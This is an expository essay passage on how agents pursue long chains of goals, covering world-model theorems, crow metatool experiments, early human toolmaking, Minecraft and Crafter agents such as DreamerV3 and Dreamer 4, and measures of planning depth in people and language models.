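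Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough. The two ten-press tasks, written out in full, list 1,024 possible orders of restarts and failures. A goal in the simpler family has only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, as in the experiment. If the restart probability is 0.3, the best possible robot prefers three failures in a row (34%) to a single restart (30%), and a single restart to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32. With such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

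This strengthens the theorem, since it applies to agents that can handle far fewer goals. It also makes the theorem weaker evidence about general intelligence, because an agent can meet the condition with good probability estimates and some arithmetic.

### Containing a model and using one

"Contain" would be more accurate than "need" in the title that the conference proceedings give the paper, *General agents need world models* (2025). An engineer could work out the best opening action for every goal in the proof and store the answers in a table inside a robot. An examiner could then recover the transition probabilities from the robot's choices, because the engineer used those probabilities to fill in the table. The robot would contain a world model in the paper's sense, even though it only looked up answers.

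Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. An agent that meets the theorem's condition can't be following a single script for all goals, but it could be following a separate, good enough script for each one.

An agent can also know more than its choices reveal. If it predicts well but plans badly, it may fail at so many goals that the method recovers little of its world model. Researchers who can inspect the agent's internal workings may still find the model there.

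Richens and colleagues argue that no agent can learn to reach a wide range of long-term goals without learning a world model, and that this removes a key motivation for "model-free" methods, which train agents without an explicit model. The first claim follows if a world model means information that an examiner could recover from the agent's choices. The second is less secure, because practising tasks may still be an easier way to acquire this information than learning to predict every state.

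### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extended it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The restriction matters because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between lamp and horn achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about the button.

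The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to 0.12 at depth 101 and from 0.02 to 0.03 at depth 1,001.

Cifuentes then removed the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. The theorem holds even if every state looks identical, as in a completely dark workshop, because moving at random is good enough. The robot in the dark can still make the best opening choice if its policy reflects how often the button works, and it may complete the task without detecting that it has.

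The extension depends on describing goals by the machine's true state. If the goals concern only what the robot observes, and everything looks the same to it, every policy does equally well and we can learn nothing from its choices. Success at goals the agent can't check is an odd standard of competence, so we can learn little from this extension about how people or robots cope with missing information.

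### New goals and new environments

All of these results apply to an environment whose rules stay the same. Richens and colleagues use "task generalisation" for success at new goals in that environment and "domain generalisation" for success after its rules change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

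Domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than reaching goals in one environment. Suppose a gauge and a warning light on the machine always change together. The robot can reach any goal in the workshop if it knows how likely each combination of readings is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether the gauge controls the light or the light's circuit controls the gauge. But if a technician forces the light on, the robot needs to know which controls the other to predict the gauge's reading. A high score on deep goals in one environment is therefore poor evidence that an agent will cope in another.

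An agent may not need a complete model of its environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) considers agents that are competent only with afforded actions, meaning those that suit the situation. Their policies encode an accurate model of what those actions do, but not necessarily of anything else. By this argument, an agent that succeeds by calling people must know a good deal about what people do when asked, but it may know nothing about the equipment they use, such as cranes.

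An agent that reaches many useful goals through one set of actions may need to model only the part of the world that those actions affect. This qualifies a larger claim by Richens and colleagues that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. It proves that if two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with a different memory in each. If the memory is also good enough to estimate the value of certain test goals, an examiner can recover the local transition probabilities from it.

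The experiment used a maze called ForkWorld. The agent walks down a corridor to a fork and must take the upper or lower arm, depending on its goal. In one version, the up and down controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. Over eight training runs, an agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, and three kinds of agent with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. An agent without memory that was given a label identifying the version succeeded every time.

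These figures overstate how much memory matters, since an agent that picked one arm and stuck to it would succeed half the time. Yamin and colleagues attribute the 19% to conflicting training signals. Training difficulties probably held back the agents with memory too, because one with both memory and the label succeeded only 78% of the time.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After they had tried an arm and come back, it was 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory and still 50% accurate for the one without.

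The result at first arrival means that no agent in ForkWorld can meet the theorem's strict standard, which requires knowing about the controls before trying them. The maze therefore illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The agents with memory did well by making a minor mistake and remembering the result, which was possible only because they could walk back to the fork.

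## Beavers, crows and early humans: long chains of action in nature

A beaver gnaws through trunks, drags the branches to a stream, wedges them across the current and packs the gaps with mud. After hundreds of such steps it has a pond. Honeybees building a comb complete an even longer chain, because thousands of them work on it together. The number of steps is a poor measure of intelligence, because it would rank building a dam or a comb above most of what a person does in a day.

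But each of these chains of action leads to one kind of result, and most of the steps were found by evolution. Beavers that built leaky dams presumably left fewer offspring, so beavers today are born with much of the behavior needed to build good ones. People aren't born knowing how to build dams or honeycombs, but they have learned to make both. They build dams to water fields, grind grain and generate electricity, and they put honeycomb cores inside aircraft panels and cheap doors.

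### How fixed the animals' chains are

Experiments partly support the contrast. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised beavers that had never seen a dam, and they still built dams. The sound of running water alone was enough to make them build, and they piled material against a loudspeaker that played it. However, beavers also fit each dam to its site and use stones or maize stalks where branches are scarce.

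Some wasps use an object as a hammer to close their burrows. Haidle (2014), in *Building a bridge*, counts this among the few cases of animal tool use that probably depend mainly on instinct. One of these wasps, *Sphex*, is famous for its rigid behaviour. It leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of the burrow, checks inside, then drags the cricket in. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a little during each check, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and checked again, about forty times. In a less often retold sequel, wasps from another colony stopped checking after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in.

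Bumblebees can even learn a task unlike anything in their natural lives. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught some to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee roll the farthest of three balls, then rolled the nearest one, even when it was a different colour. Insects therefore differ from people in degree, though enormously.

### Using one tool to get another

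New Caledonian crows use trimmed twigs to pull insects out of dead wood. *Tool-Related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows*, by Bluff, Weir and colleagues, reports that young crows begin to handle tools even without a chance to learn from others, so a crow with a stick may be acting largely on an inherited tendency. A metatool problem is more revealing because the crow must use one tool to get another, and the first tool brings no food.

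Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2010) gave crows a three-stage problem. A short stick hung on a string, a long stick lay out of reach in a box, and food lay in a hole too deep for the short stick. The crow had to pull up the string, use the short stick to draw out the long one, and use the long one to get the food.

Bownds (2010), in *More on clever crows and complex cognition*, quotes a review that describes an experiment with seven wild crows. The crows first learned that the short stick was useless for getting food, and began to ignore or reject it. The researchers then taught a training group the separate actions, including how to extract a long stick with a short one. An innovation group had used strings and tools only to get food directly. The training group put the actions together in the right order on the first trial, and crows in the innovation group also solved the problem.

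Chaining is the main alternative to planning as an explanation for long sequences of actions. Suppose a crow learns that it can get meat with a long stick. The stick then becomes rewarding in itself, and so does any action that produces one. A trainer can add earlier steps one at a time in this way until the animal performs a long routine in which each object prompts the next action, without the animal ever considering the routine as a whole.

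The short stick had never led to food, so getting it shouldn't have rewarded a crow for pulling the string. This counts against chaining. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows had applied a general rule that tools can get objects that are out of reach. But the crows could see all three stages at once, so a crow that noticed the long stick could have looked for something to reach it with, then dealt with the food afterwards. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues tested seven captive birds on tasks with up to three tools and warned that several mental processes can produce such sequences.

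How well a crow pulls up meat on a string depends heavily on what it can see. Some birds do this without training, but each pull brings the meat closer and so rewards the bird for pulling, which means the behavior may not require insight. Taylor, Medina and colleagues restricted the crows' view during the task in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* (2010). Experienced crows became less efficient and made more errors, while inexperienced ones either failed or succeeded by trial and error. When a mirror restored the view, two inexperienced crows did as well as the experienced ones.

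### Hiding the next step

In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues therefore put each stage out of sight of the others. A wooden screen had a large compartment on each of three sides and a small one on the fourth. One large compartment held meat, another a useful tool, and the third a distractor. The crow inspected all three for a minute, then a researcher put a starting tool in the small compartment.

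The meat and tools sat either in a tube, which a crow could empty with a stick, or on a platform, which collapsed when a crow dropped a stone on it. In the stick version, the crow had to use a short stick to pull a stone out of a tube, ignore another tube containing a long stick, and drop the stone on the platform to release the meat. In the stone version, it had to use a stone to get a long stick, then use the stick to get meat from a tube. To pass, a crow had to get 16 of 20 trials right. Choosing at random between two options would average 10.

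| Experiment | Crows tested | Crows that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, stick version | 14 | 11 |
| 1, stone version | 14 | 4 |
| 2, both versions mixed with a shortcut | 8 | 4 |
| 3, same tool in two apparatuses, stick version | 3 | 3 |
| 3, same tool in two apparatuses, stone version | 3 | 1 |

The distractor tests for chaining, since a crow that found any tool rewarding should have gone for the long stick as readily as the stone. But many of the crows needed more than 20 trials to pass, which is enough to learn the rule "if I start with a stick, fetch the stone". Following that rule requires a crow to remember where the stone is, but not to plan. The birds that did well from the start are better evidence of planning. One, named Saturn, got all 20 stick trials right, which a bird choosing randomly between two options would do about once in a million attempts.

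The shortcut trials in the second experiment address the same worry. The crow started with a stone, as in the stone version, but could use it to release the meat directly, and the other two compartments held sticks it didn't need. A habit of using stones to fetch sticks would lead to the wrong first move, so choosing correctly depended on remembering where the meat was. Four of the eight crows passed, after 25 to 69 trials, and Saturn failed. But the pass mark covered all three kinds of trial together, and only about a third were shortcuts, so a crow could pass even if it got four of its six or seven shortcuts wrong.

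In the third experiment, both the useful apparatus and the distractor held the same tool, and the crow had to pick the apparatus that its starting tool could open. In the stick version, three crows chose correctly in 18, 17 and 16 of their first 20 trials. Gruber and colleagues regard these results as spontaneous planning with a new kind of information. A simpler explanation is that earlier training had taught the crows to use sticks on tubes and stones on platforms. But no crow passed the stone version within 20 trials, even though that habit should have helped just as much there. Stones may be harder for birds that use sticks in the wild.

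Gruber and colleagues also wanted to know whether the crows chose before they moved. In 2018 they stopped any trial in which a crow carried its tool to an apparatus, looked and turned away. They had allowed this in 2017, but when they excluded those trials, one crow was still correct in 12 of 14 trials and another in 14 of 18.

They call their evidence of planning conclusive, and a later review, *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, accepts that the crows planned up to three steps ahead. The results make it likely that some crows choose a first move with a later, hidden step in mind. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* reports further experimental support. Three of four crows picked different objects depending on which apparatus they had seen a researcher set up earlier, although five other crows had failed the initial training.

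An animal can plan a few steps ahead without deeply understanding how tools work. Taylor (2020), who worked on both metatool experiments, later reviewed growing evidence that these crows can't reason about causal mechanisms they can't observe. Bluff and colleagues concluded in their review that there is no adequate non-verbal test for understanding.

### The distance between a problem and its solution

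Archaeologists can't run experiments on extinct humans, so they work from the objects those humans left behind. *What Early Sapiens Cognition Can Teach Us* describes the usual approach as a kind of reverse engineering, in which researchers reconstruct the steps behind an artefact and then infer the mental abilities those steps required.

Miriam Haidle's version uses the "problem-solution distance", an idea she takes from the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, which describes how far behaviour departs from the direct route between a need and its satisfaction. A hungry sheep takes the direct route by bending down and eating. Haidle draws each case as a diagram, called a cognigram, that shows what the animal must attend to and the actions it takes.

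| | Things to attend to | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep eating grass | 2: hunger, grass | 3: bend, rip, feed |
| Chimpanzee fishing for termites | 4: hunger, termites, place, probe | 7: search for a probe, obtain it, carry it, insert it, catch termites, strip them off, eat |

The bow and arrow is much more complicated. Marlize Lombard and Haidle divided its manufacture and use into more than two dozen modules, blocks of behaviour such as mixing glue from resin and ochre. Each module has its own objects and actions, so comparing 24 with 7 greatly understates the gap between the bow and the termite probe.

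Haidle cares less about the total than about how the tools affect one another. A chimpanzee moves its probe directly. An archer lets go of a string, the bow drives the arrow, and the arrow wounds the animal. She places this kind of tool use late in a sequence:

| How the tools work together | Example | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One tool makes another | Hammerstone and cutting flake | 2.6 million years ago |
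| Different parts form one tool | Stone blade in a handle | 200,000 years ago |
| One tool controls another | Bow and arrow | 64,000 years ago |

A short job and a long one can belong at the same point in this sequence. Striking a flake from a stone takes minutes, while making the 300,000-year-old wooden spears found at Schöningen in Germany probably took several days. Haidle puts both in the first row because each uses one tool to make another.

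The metatool crows don't quite qualify for that row, because they fetched a second tool but didn't make one. Haidle wrote in 2014 that nobody had seen a wild animal use a tool to make another tool. Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned to strike stone flakes, but only with years of training by humans.

### Who divides the steps, and who supplies the plan

The number of actions depends on who draws the diagram. Haidle describes the sheep's meal in three ways, which come to one, three or six actions if becoming full doesn't count. In the longest version the sheep opens its mouth, chews, tastes and swallows, which brings it within one action of the chimpanzee.

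Haidle replies that splitting an action doesn't change the main objects or their effects on each other, so it's still true that only the chimpanzee uses a tool. This is a good reason to compare the diagrams' structure instead of counting actions, but choosing what counts as an object also takes judgement. For example, Haidle lists the termite mound's location as a separate thing for the chimpanzee to attend to, though the sheep also has to find a place with grass.

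Culture makes it even harder to infer intelligence from the diagram. As Haidle points out, people usually learn at least part of the process of making advanced tools from others, rather than inventing it all from scratch. A hunter who learned bow-making from a parent could carry out two dozen modules without having devised any of them, much as a caller can make two hundred telephone calls by reading from a script. The length of the chain then reflects what generations of people discovered and passed on.

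People may not need this help to make simple tools. Claudio Tennie and William Snyder gave 28 adults a box with money inside, along with a glass hemisphere, a pebble and a block of granite. None had studied archaeology, but between them they reinvented the earliest stone-working techniques, according to the University of Tübingen's *early stone tools were not rocket science*. The researchers conclude that the oldest stone tools aren't evidence of cultural transmission. But the participants had grown up around knives and broken glass, so they knew what a sharp edge was for. The experiment shows that people can rediscover the techniques without a teacher, but it doesn't show that someone without any culture would.

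### Substitution, reuse and first attempts

When an agent completes a long chain of actions, an observer can look for better evidence of intelligence by blocking a step and seeing whether the agent finds a substitute. The obstacle, like a new goal, should be one that nobody prepared the agent for. Fabre's wasps faced a mild version of this test, and the two colonies responded differently. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, researchers gave eight crows pieces that were too short to reach the food. Four of the crows joined pieces together without training, and one made tools from three and four pieces.

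The observer can also change the goal and see whether the agent reuses a step. A hammerstone that opens nuts can also make a blade, and the glue used in a bow-and-arrow set has other uses. *New Caledonian crows use tools for non-foraging activities* (2010) argues that tool use is unlikely to reflect complex cognition if an animal uses tools only on targets such as food and needs long experience to change how it uses them. As the title indicates, these crows also use tools for purposes other than finding food. An agent trained on one long sequence in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building, might make a pickaxe every time but fail to use it for any other goal.

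A first attempt is more informative than a later one, because success on the fortieth trial may come from learning during the first thirty-nine. But the observer has to know what the agent did before the test. In one experiment described in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, only two chimpanzees used sticks to rake in food at first. After three days with the sticks, all the chimpanzees solved the problem within 20 seconds. Anyone who saw only the final test might have credited them all with sudden insight. For the same reason, the innovation group's success in the 2010 metatool experiment is more impressive than that of the training group, which had already practised every step.

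## Minecraft: goals that depend on a tree of earlier goals

Minecraft's landscape consists of one-metre blocks that the player can mine and build with. Researchers can ask a program that plays the game to put an old skill to a new use, which archaeologists can't ask of an extinct toolmaker. The researchers know every recipe in the game, can check what the program practised beforehand, and can set it a new goal at any time.

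The game also limits the player's actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave their program 23 keys and 121 mouse movements. Yet in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) counted more than 350 recipes in the game, and most of the items these recipes produce require other items first.

### From a log to a diamond

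The goal that researchers have studied most is to mine a diamond, starting with nothing:

1. Chop wood and turn the logs into planks.
2. Make sticks and a crafting table from the planks.
3. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table and use it to mine stone.
4. Make a stone pickaxe and use it to mine iron ore.
5. Build a furnace from eight more pieces of stone and smelt the ore into three iron ingots.
6. Make an iron pickaxe from the ingots and two sticks, then dig deep underground for a diamond.

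The number of steps in this chain depends on what counts as a step. Researchers usually count 12 milestones, one for each new kind of item. A plan that Hafner and colleagues wrote for their program has 25 lines, partly because it calls for a new crafting table at three points. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second, which averages 2,000 per milestone. Most of these actions involve no new decision, since holding down one key to walk for a minute counts as 1,200 actions.

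A program that knows the milestones can still fail at the key presses. Suppose a block takes three seconds to break, so the player has to hold the button for 60 actions in a row. A program that has a 95% chance of holding the button at each action will break the block in fewer than one attempt in twenty.

The list of milestones makes the diamond look like the end of a line, in which each product has only one use, which is to get the next. If the whole game were like that, the farthest point an agent reached would describe everything it could make. But the recipes form a branching tree, with wood at the trunk. Sticks go into pickaxes, and also into torches, ladders and fences. Three iron ingots can become a pickaxe or a bucket, and two can become shears. An agent that can make ingots is one step away from all of these, provided it knows what else ingots are for. (Some branches rejoin, since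 an iron pickaxe needs both sticks and ingots, so "tree" is a loose term.)

An examiner who asks for a diamond every time can't tell whether an agent knows the tree of goals or only the path to a diamond. Asking for a bucket and then a ladder would show which.

### Crafter's score

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simpler relative of Minecraft. Each game has a new map on a flat grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the player has 17 actions. Each tool has its own action, so making a pickaxe takes one action once the player has the materials and is standing near a table. *CrafterDojo* (2025) compares Crafter's role to that of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which vision researchers test ideas before trying harder problems.

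Crafter has 22 achievements. Some depend on one another, as in the chain that leads to a diamond, while others, such as drinking water, need no tools at all. For each achievement, the researcher records the percentage of games, s, in which the agent unlocked it at least once. The score is

S = exp((1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1, summing over the 22 achievements.

The score is a geometric mean, except that the formula adds 1 to every percentage and subtracts 1 at the end, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. Repeating an achievement within a game earns nothing.

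Suppose 11 of the achievements are easy and 11 are hard, and two agents unlock them at these rates:

| Agent | Each easy achievement | Each hard achievement | Average unlocked per game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100% | 0% | 11.0 | 9.0% |
| Explorer | 90% | 1% | 10.0 | 12.5% |

The explorer unlocks fewer achievements per game but gets the higher score. Going from 0% to 1% doubles the quantity 1 + s, and so does going from 49% to 99%, so the two improvements count equally. Hafner wanted something like this because, in his view, starting to find a diamond in one game out of a hundred is real progress, while raising the success rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95% is not. That makes sense for measuring exploration, but the explorer's higher score doesn't mean it can find a diamond reliably.

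The ranking also depends on writing the rates as percentages. If we write them as fractions between 0 and 1, the same formula gives the specialist 0.41 and the explorer 0.39. So the added 1 determines how much a rare success counts, much as the arbitrary floor did in Fourati's average.

In Hafner's tests, human experts scored 50.5%, the best program 10.0% and random play 1.6%. The programs' scores cover every game they played in their first million steps, including the poor early ones, so they reflect how quickly a program picks up a range of skills as well as what it can do by the end.

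### Two ways to learn to find a diamond

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues describe DreamerV3 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Nature, 2025). To their knowledge, DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human play or a graded series of lessons. It learns a world model from its own play and practises on the model's predictions.

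In the earlier preprint, Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. In each game, an agent received one point the first time it reached each of the 12 milestones. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, but each played at least 2,700 games, so even an agent with one chance in a thousand per game would probably have found one. By the end of training, the agents found a diamond in 0.4% of games. Three other learning algorithms never found any.

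Scientific American (2025) reports that DreamerV3 takes around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. A whole training run also takes nine days of computing time and contains about 58 days of play at normal speed.

The researchers simplified the controls. DreamerV3 made a tool with a single command, while a human player arranges materials on the screen. The researchers also changed how blocks break, because a program that chooses partly at random rarely holds a key down for long enough. These changes remove many key presses but leave the tree of recipes the same. The points for milestones helped more, because DreamerV3 didn't have to work out that a furnace was worth making, though it still had to discover how to make one and how much stone to collect.

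Dreamer 4 learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, then practised inside that model without playing Minecraft itself during training. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 hour-long games with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and it found a diamond in seven of them.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human play | None | 2,541 hours |
| Practice in the real game | About 1,400 hours | None |
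| Crafting | One command per item | Mouse and keyboard |
| Longest game | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Help along the way | Points for 12 milestones | A plan with 25 lines, plus rewards for sub-tasks |
| Games with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The last row doesn't show that Dreamer 4 is the better player. Seven successes in 1,000 games are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 1.4%, and Dreamer 4's games lasted up to twice as long. How little data it needed is more impressive. VPT, an earlier program from OpenAI, learned from 270,000 hours of web video and did not regularly get past making sticks. It found diamonds only after another 194,000 hours of practice in the game.

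Dreamer 4's results for the later milestones show where it got stuck:

| Milestone | Share of all games | Share of games that reached the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1% | |
| Iron ore | 66.7% | 74% |
| Iron ingot | 39.5% | 59% |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0% | 73% |
| Diamond | 0.7% | 2% |

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 290 games but found a diamond in only seven of them. This suggests that the length of the chain isn't the main obstacle, because that would spread the losses across the steps. Dreamer 4 wasn't short of time either, since it had the pickaxe after 13 minutes on average. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground, so the last step is a long search. Dreamer 4's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it keeps no record of which tunnels it has already dug, which may be part of the reason it failed.

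Dreamer 4 also didn't work out the order of the steps. The researchers supplied it in the 25-line plan, which gave the agent its next sub-task throughout each test, from "mine log" to "mine diamond". Carrying out those sub-tasks from the picture on a screen is still difficult. The researchers name the automatic discovery of such sub-goals as future work.

### The learner and the trained agent

An agent that has learned to find diamonds has shown it can reach a goal that depends on many earlier ones, but not that it can reach a wide range of goals. DreamerV3 has to find its own way to trees and ore in a new landscape every game, so it can't be following a fixed script. But training fixed its goal, and it has no input for a different one, so nobody can ask it for a bucket. Dreamer 4 does accept instructions, but only for 20 tasks, all of them part of getting a diamond.

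DreamerV3's designers could fairly reply that they claim generality for the learning algorithm. With largely the same settings, it learned more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and the control of simulated robots, and often did better than algorithms that experts had tuned for those tasks. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Scientific American that this was "a notoriously hard problem". Hafner and colleagues used a smaller network for robot control and varied how often the program relearned from stored experience, but they didn't adjust the learning rate or most other settings for each domain. Such adjustment takes up much of the work in this field.

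The researchers still trained a separate agent for each task, so the one that mines diamonds can't play Atari games. They mention a single world model across domains as future work.

Whether DreamerV3 is general depends on what we count as the agent. Legg and Hutter treat learning as part of the test, so on their definition we could count the algorithm and its training together as one agent, which would be broad but extremely slow. A new goal in Minecraft may take another 1,400 hours of practice, somebody has to write the rewards, and nothing learned for the previous goal carries over. A person is both the learner and the trained agent, so someone who has made an iron pickaxe and now wants a bucket only has to look up the recipe.

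Researchers could measure the two kinds of generality separately by giving a trained agent a new goal and counting the extra hours of practice it needs. Suppose an untrained agent needs 1,000 hours to learn to make a bucket. If an agent that can already find diamonds needs 950 hours, nearly all the generality is in the learning algorithm. If it needs only 10, the trained agent has already learned something useful for many goals. Neither of the Dreamer experiments in Minecraft included a test like this.

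### Language models in Minecraft, Factorio and Crafter

Anyone can give a language model a new goal by typing "make a bucket", and the model's training data probably included the recipes. When testing the model, it is hard to separate its contribution from that of the harness, the software around it that supplies its memory, tools and action format.

*MineCEraft* (2026) tests language models on construction in Minecraft. A model describes a building plan in words, then turns it into code that calls a ready-made library of skills. In *EviCraft* (2026), six models also write programs that call a library of abilities. A single line of such a program can replace hundreds of key presses, and possibly several milestones. Hafner and colleagues similarly noted that Voyager, a language-model agent that got about as far up the tree as DreamerV3, relied on scripts that programmers had written specifically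 for Minecraft. *EviCraft* gives every model the same prompt and library, so the models can be compared fairly with each other but not with Dreamer.

A model that has read the recipes can get a long way up the tree without discovering anything. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) therefore tests whether language-model agents in Minecraft can discover something by experiment and then apply it. The best models succeeded 26% of the time, though the paper dates from April 2026 and newer models may do better. The researchers traced the failures to four stages: noticing a gap in one's knowledge, running experiments, consolidating the results and applying them. Most models were weakest at applying what they knew. The strongest models increasingly failed at the first stage, because they didn't recognise what they needed to find out. An agent needs this ability once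 it leaves the familiar part of a tree, but a list of milestones doesn't test it.

Factorio is a game about building factories, so its tree consists largely of machines that make parts for other machines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025) has two kinds of test, in which language models play the game by writing code. In "lab play", the agent starts with all the necessary parts and technology, and has to build a factory that produces a given item at a given rate for 60 seconds. This removes most of the early prerequisites and leaves the problem of fitting drills, furnaces and assembling machines together. The targets range from simple items to advanced ones, so the tasks measure some breadth. In "open play", the agent is told to build the largest possible factory in an unfamiliar landscape, and has to choose its own sub-goals.

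Open play requires more planning, but its goal is about size. A mining drill keeps working after the agent has moved on, so a few good early decisions can lead to enormous output. An agent that knew one excellent factory design could do well every time without being able to build anything else.

Crafter's 22 achievements cover only one game, and a small specialist model can compete on them with a much larger, more general one. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It first imitated about 21,000 recorded decisions by a model with 27 billion parameters, then practised in the game. By the end of training it unlocked an average of 14.3 achievements per game, compared with 12 for the larger model, but the 14.3 comes from games played during training, not from a separate test.

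The specialist beat a teacher more than 5,000 times its size, but it can only play Crafter. Sorokin and colleagues had to train separate small models for shopping online and for doing household tasks in a simulated home.

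## Board games and the Tower of Hanoi: planning ahead and carrying out the plan

Dreamer 4 followed a plan that people had written, so its Minecraft results show how well it can carry out a plan but not whether it could have made one. Board games and puzzles let researchers study these two abilities separately. In a board game, choosing a good move takes thought, but making it only means putting a piece on a square. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every move, but the player may have to apply it thousands of times without a mistake.

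### How moves reveal planning depth

Planning depth is how many moves ahead an agent looks before it acts. Nobody can observe it directly, but some positions give it away because looking further ahead changes the choice. Suppose a player has two possible moves, and a rough count of each side's threats gives the resulting positions these values:

| Move | Value straight after the move | Value after the opponent's best reply |
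|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

A player who looks only at the position after their own move picks A, while one who also considers the opponent's reply picks B. A single choice of B is weak evidence of planning, since the player may have guessed or may value positions differently. With enough of the player's moves, an observer can work out which combination of position values and number of moves looked ahead best predicts those moves.

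In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had people play a larger version of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns putting a piece on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, but its rules are simple and it was new to the players, so the researchers could watch them improve.

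Their computer model of a player scores a position by weighting features, such as three pieces in line with room for a fourth. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that look bad. It imitates human mistakes by adding random noise to its scores and sometimes leaving out a feature. The researchers adjusted these settings for each person to predict their moves as accurately as possible. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the tree, counting both players' moves.

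In games between 40 people, on a board with up to 36 empty squares, the model predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. It predicted people's choices better than a model that always made a correct move, so it had predicted some of their mistakes. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares that the model considered were broadly those that people looked at (a correlation of 0.54).

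Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, and their ratings rose by 90 points, enough to win about 63% of games against their earlier selves (counting a draw as half a win). The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also rose by about one move per hundred games among 1,000 people who played on their phones.

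Deeper planning doesn't guarantee better play. When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned further ahead with more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

The estimated depths, mostly between four and six moves, are higher than players' own accounts suggest. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model plans only the first few moves firmly, because noise builds up along each line, and that it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths, but they still increase with expertise, so the increase is better established than the exact depths.

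In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) connect the result to a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may work together. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features the model uses, and a player who spots these features quickly has time to examine more positions.

How far people plan also depends on the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required between one and eight steps of planning. At every level, their initial plans best matched those of a computer planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzle required. Someone who makes a shallow plan for an easy problem may therefore be able to plan further for a harder one.

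### How far language models look ahead

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, which leaves a record that human players don't provide. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play the same four-in-a-row game against one another. They analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, mostly models from 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3. They used GPT-5 to turn each piece of reasoning into a tree of the moves it mentioned. For 98.6% of a sample of 140, GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as a human reader's.

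The deepest line considered at each turn averaged 1.78 moves across the models, with individual models' averages ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for this, depth had no detectable effect on winning, though 14 models are too few to rule out a small effect.

They then tested whether the models used the look-ahead the models had written. A formula that judged only the positions straight after each first move predicted the models' choices better than one that worked back from the ends of the tree. When only one formula was right, it was the first 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

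The researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis made little further difference.

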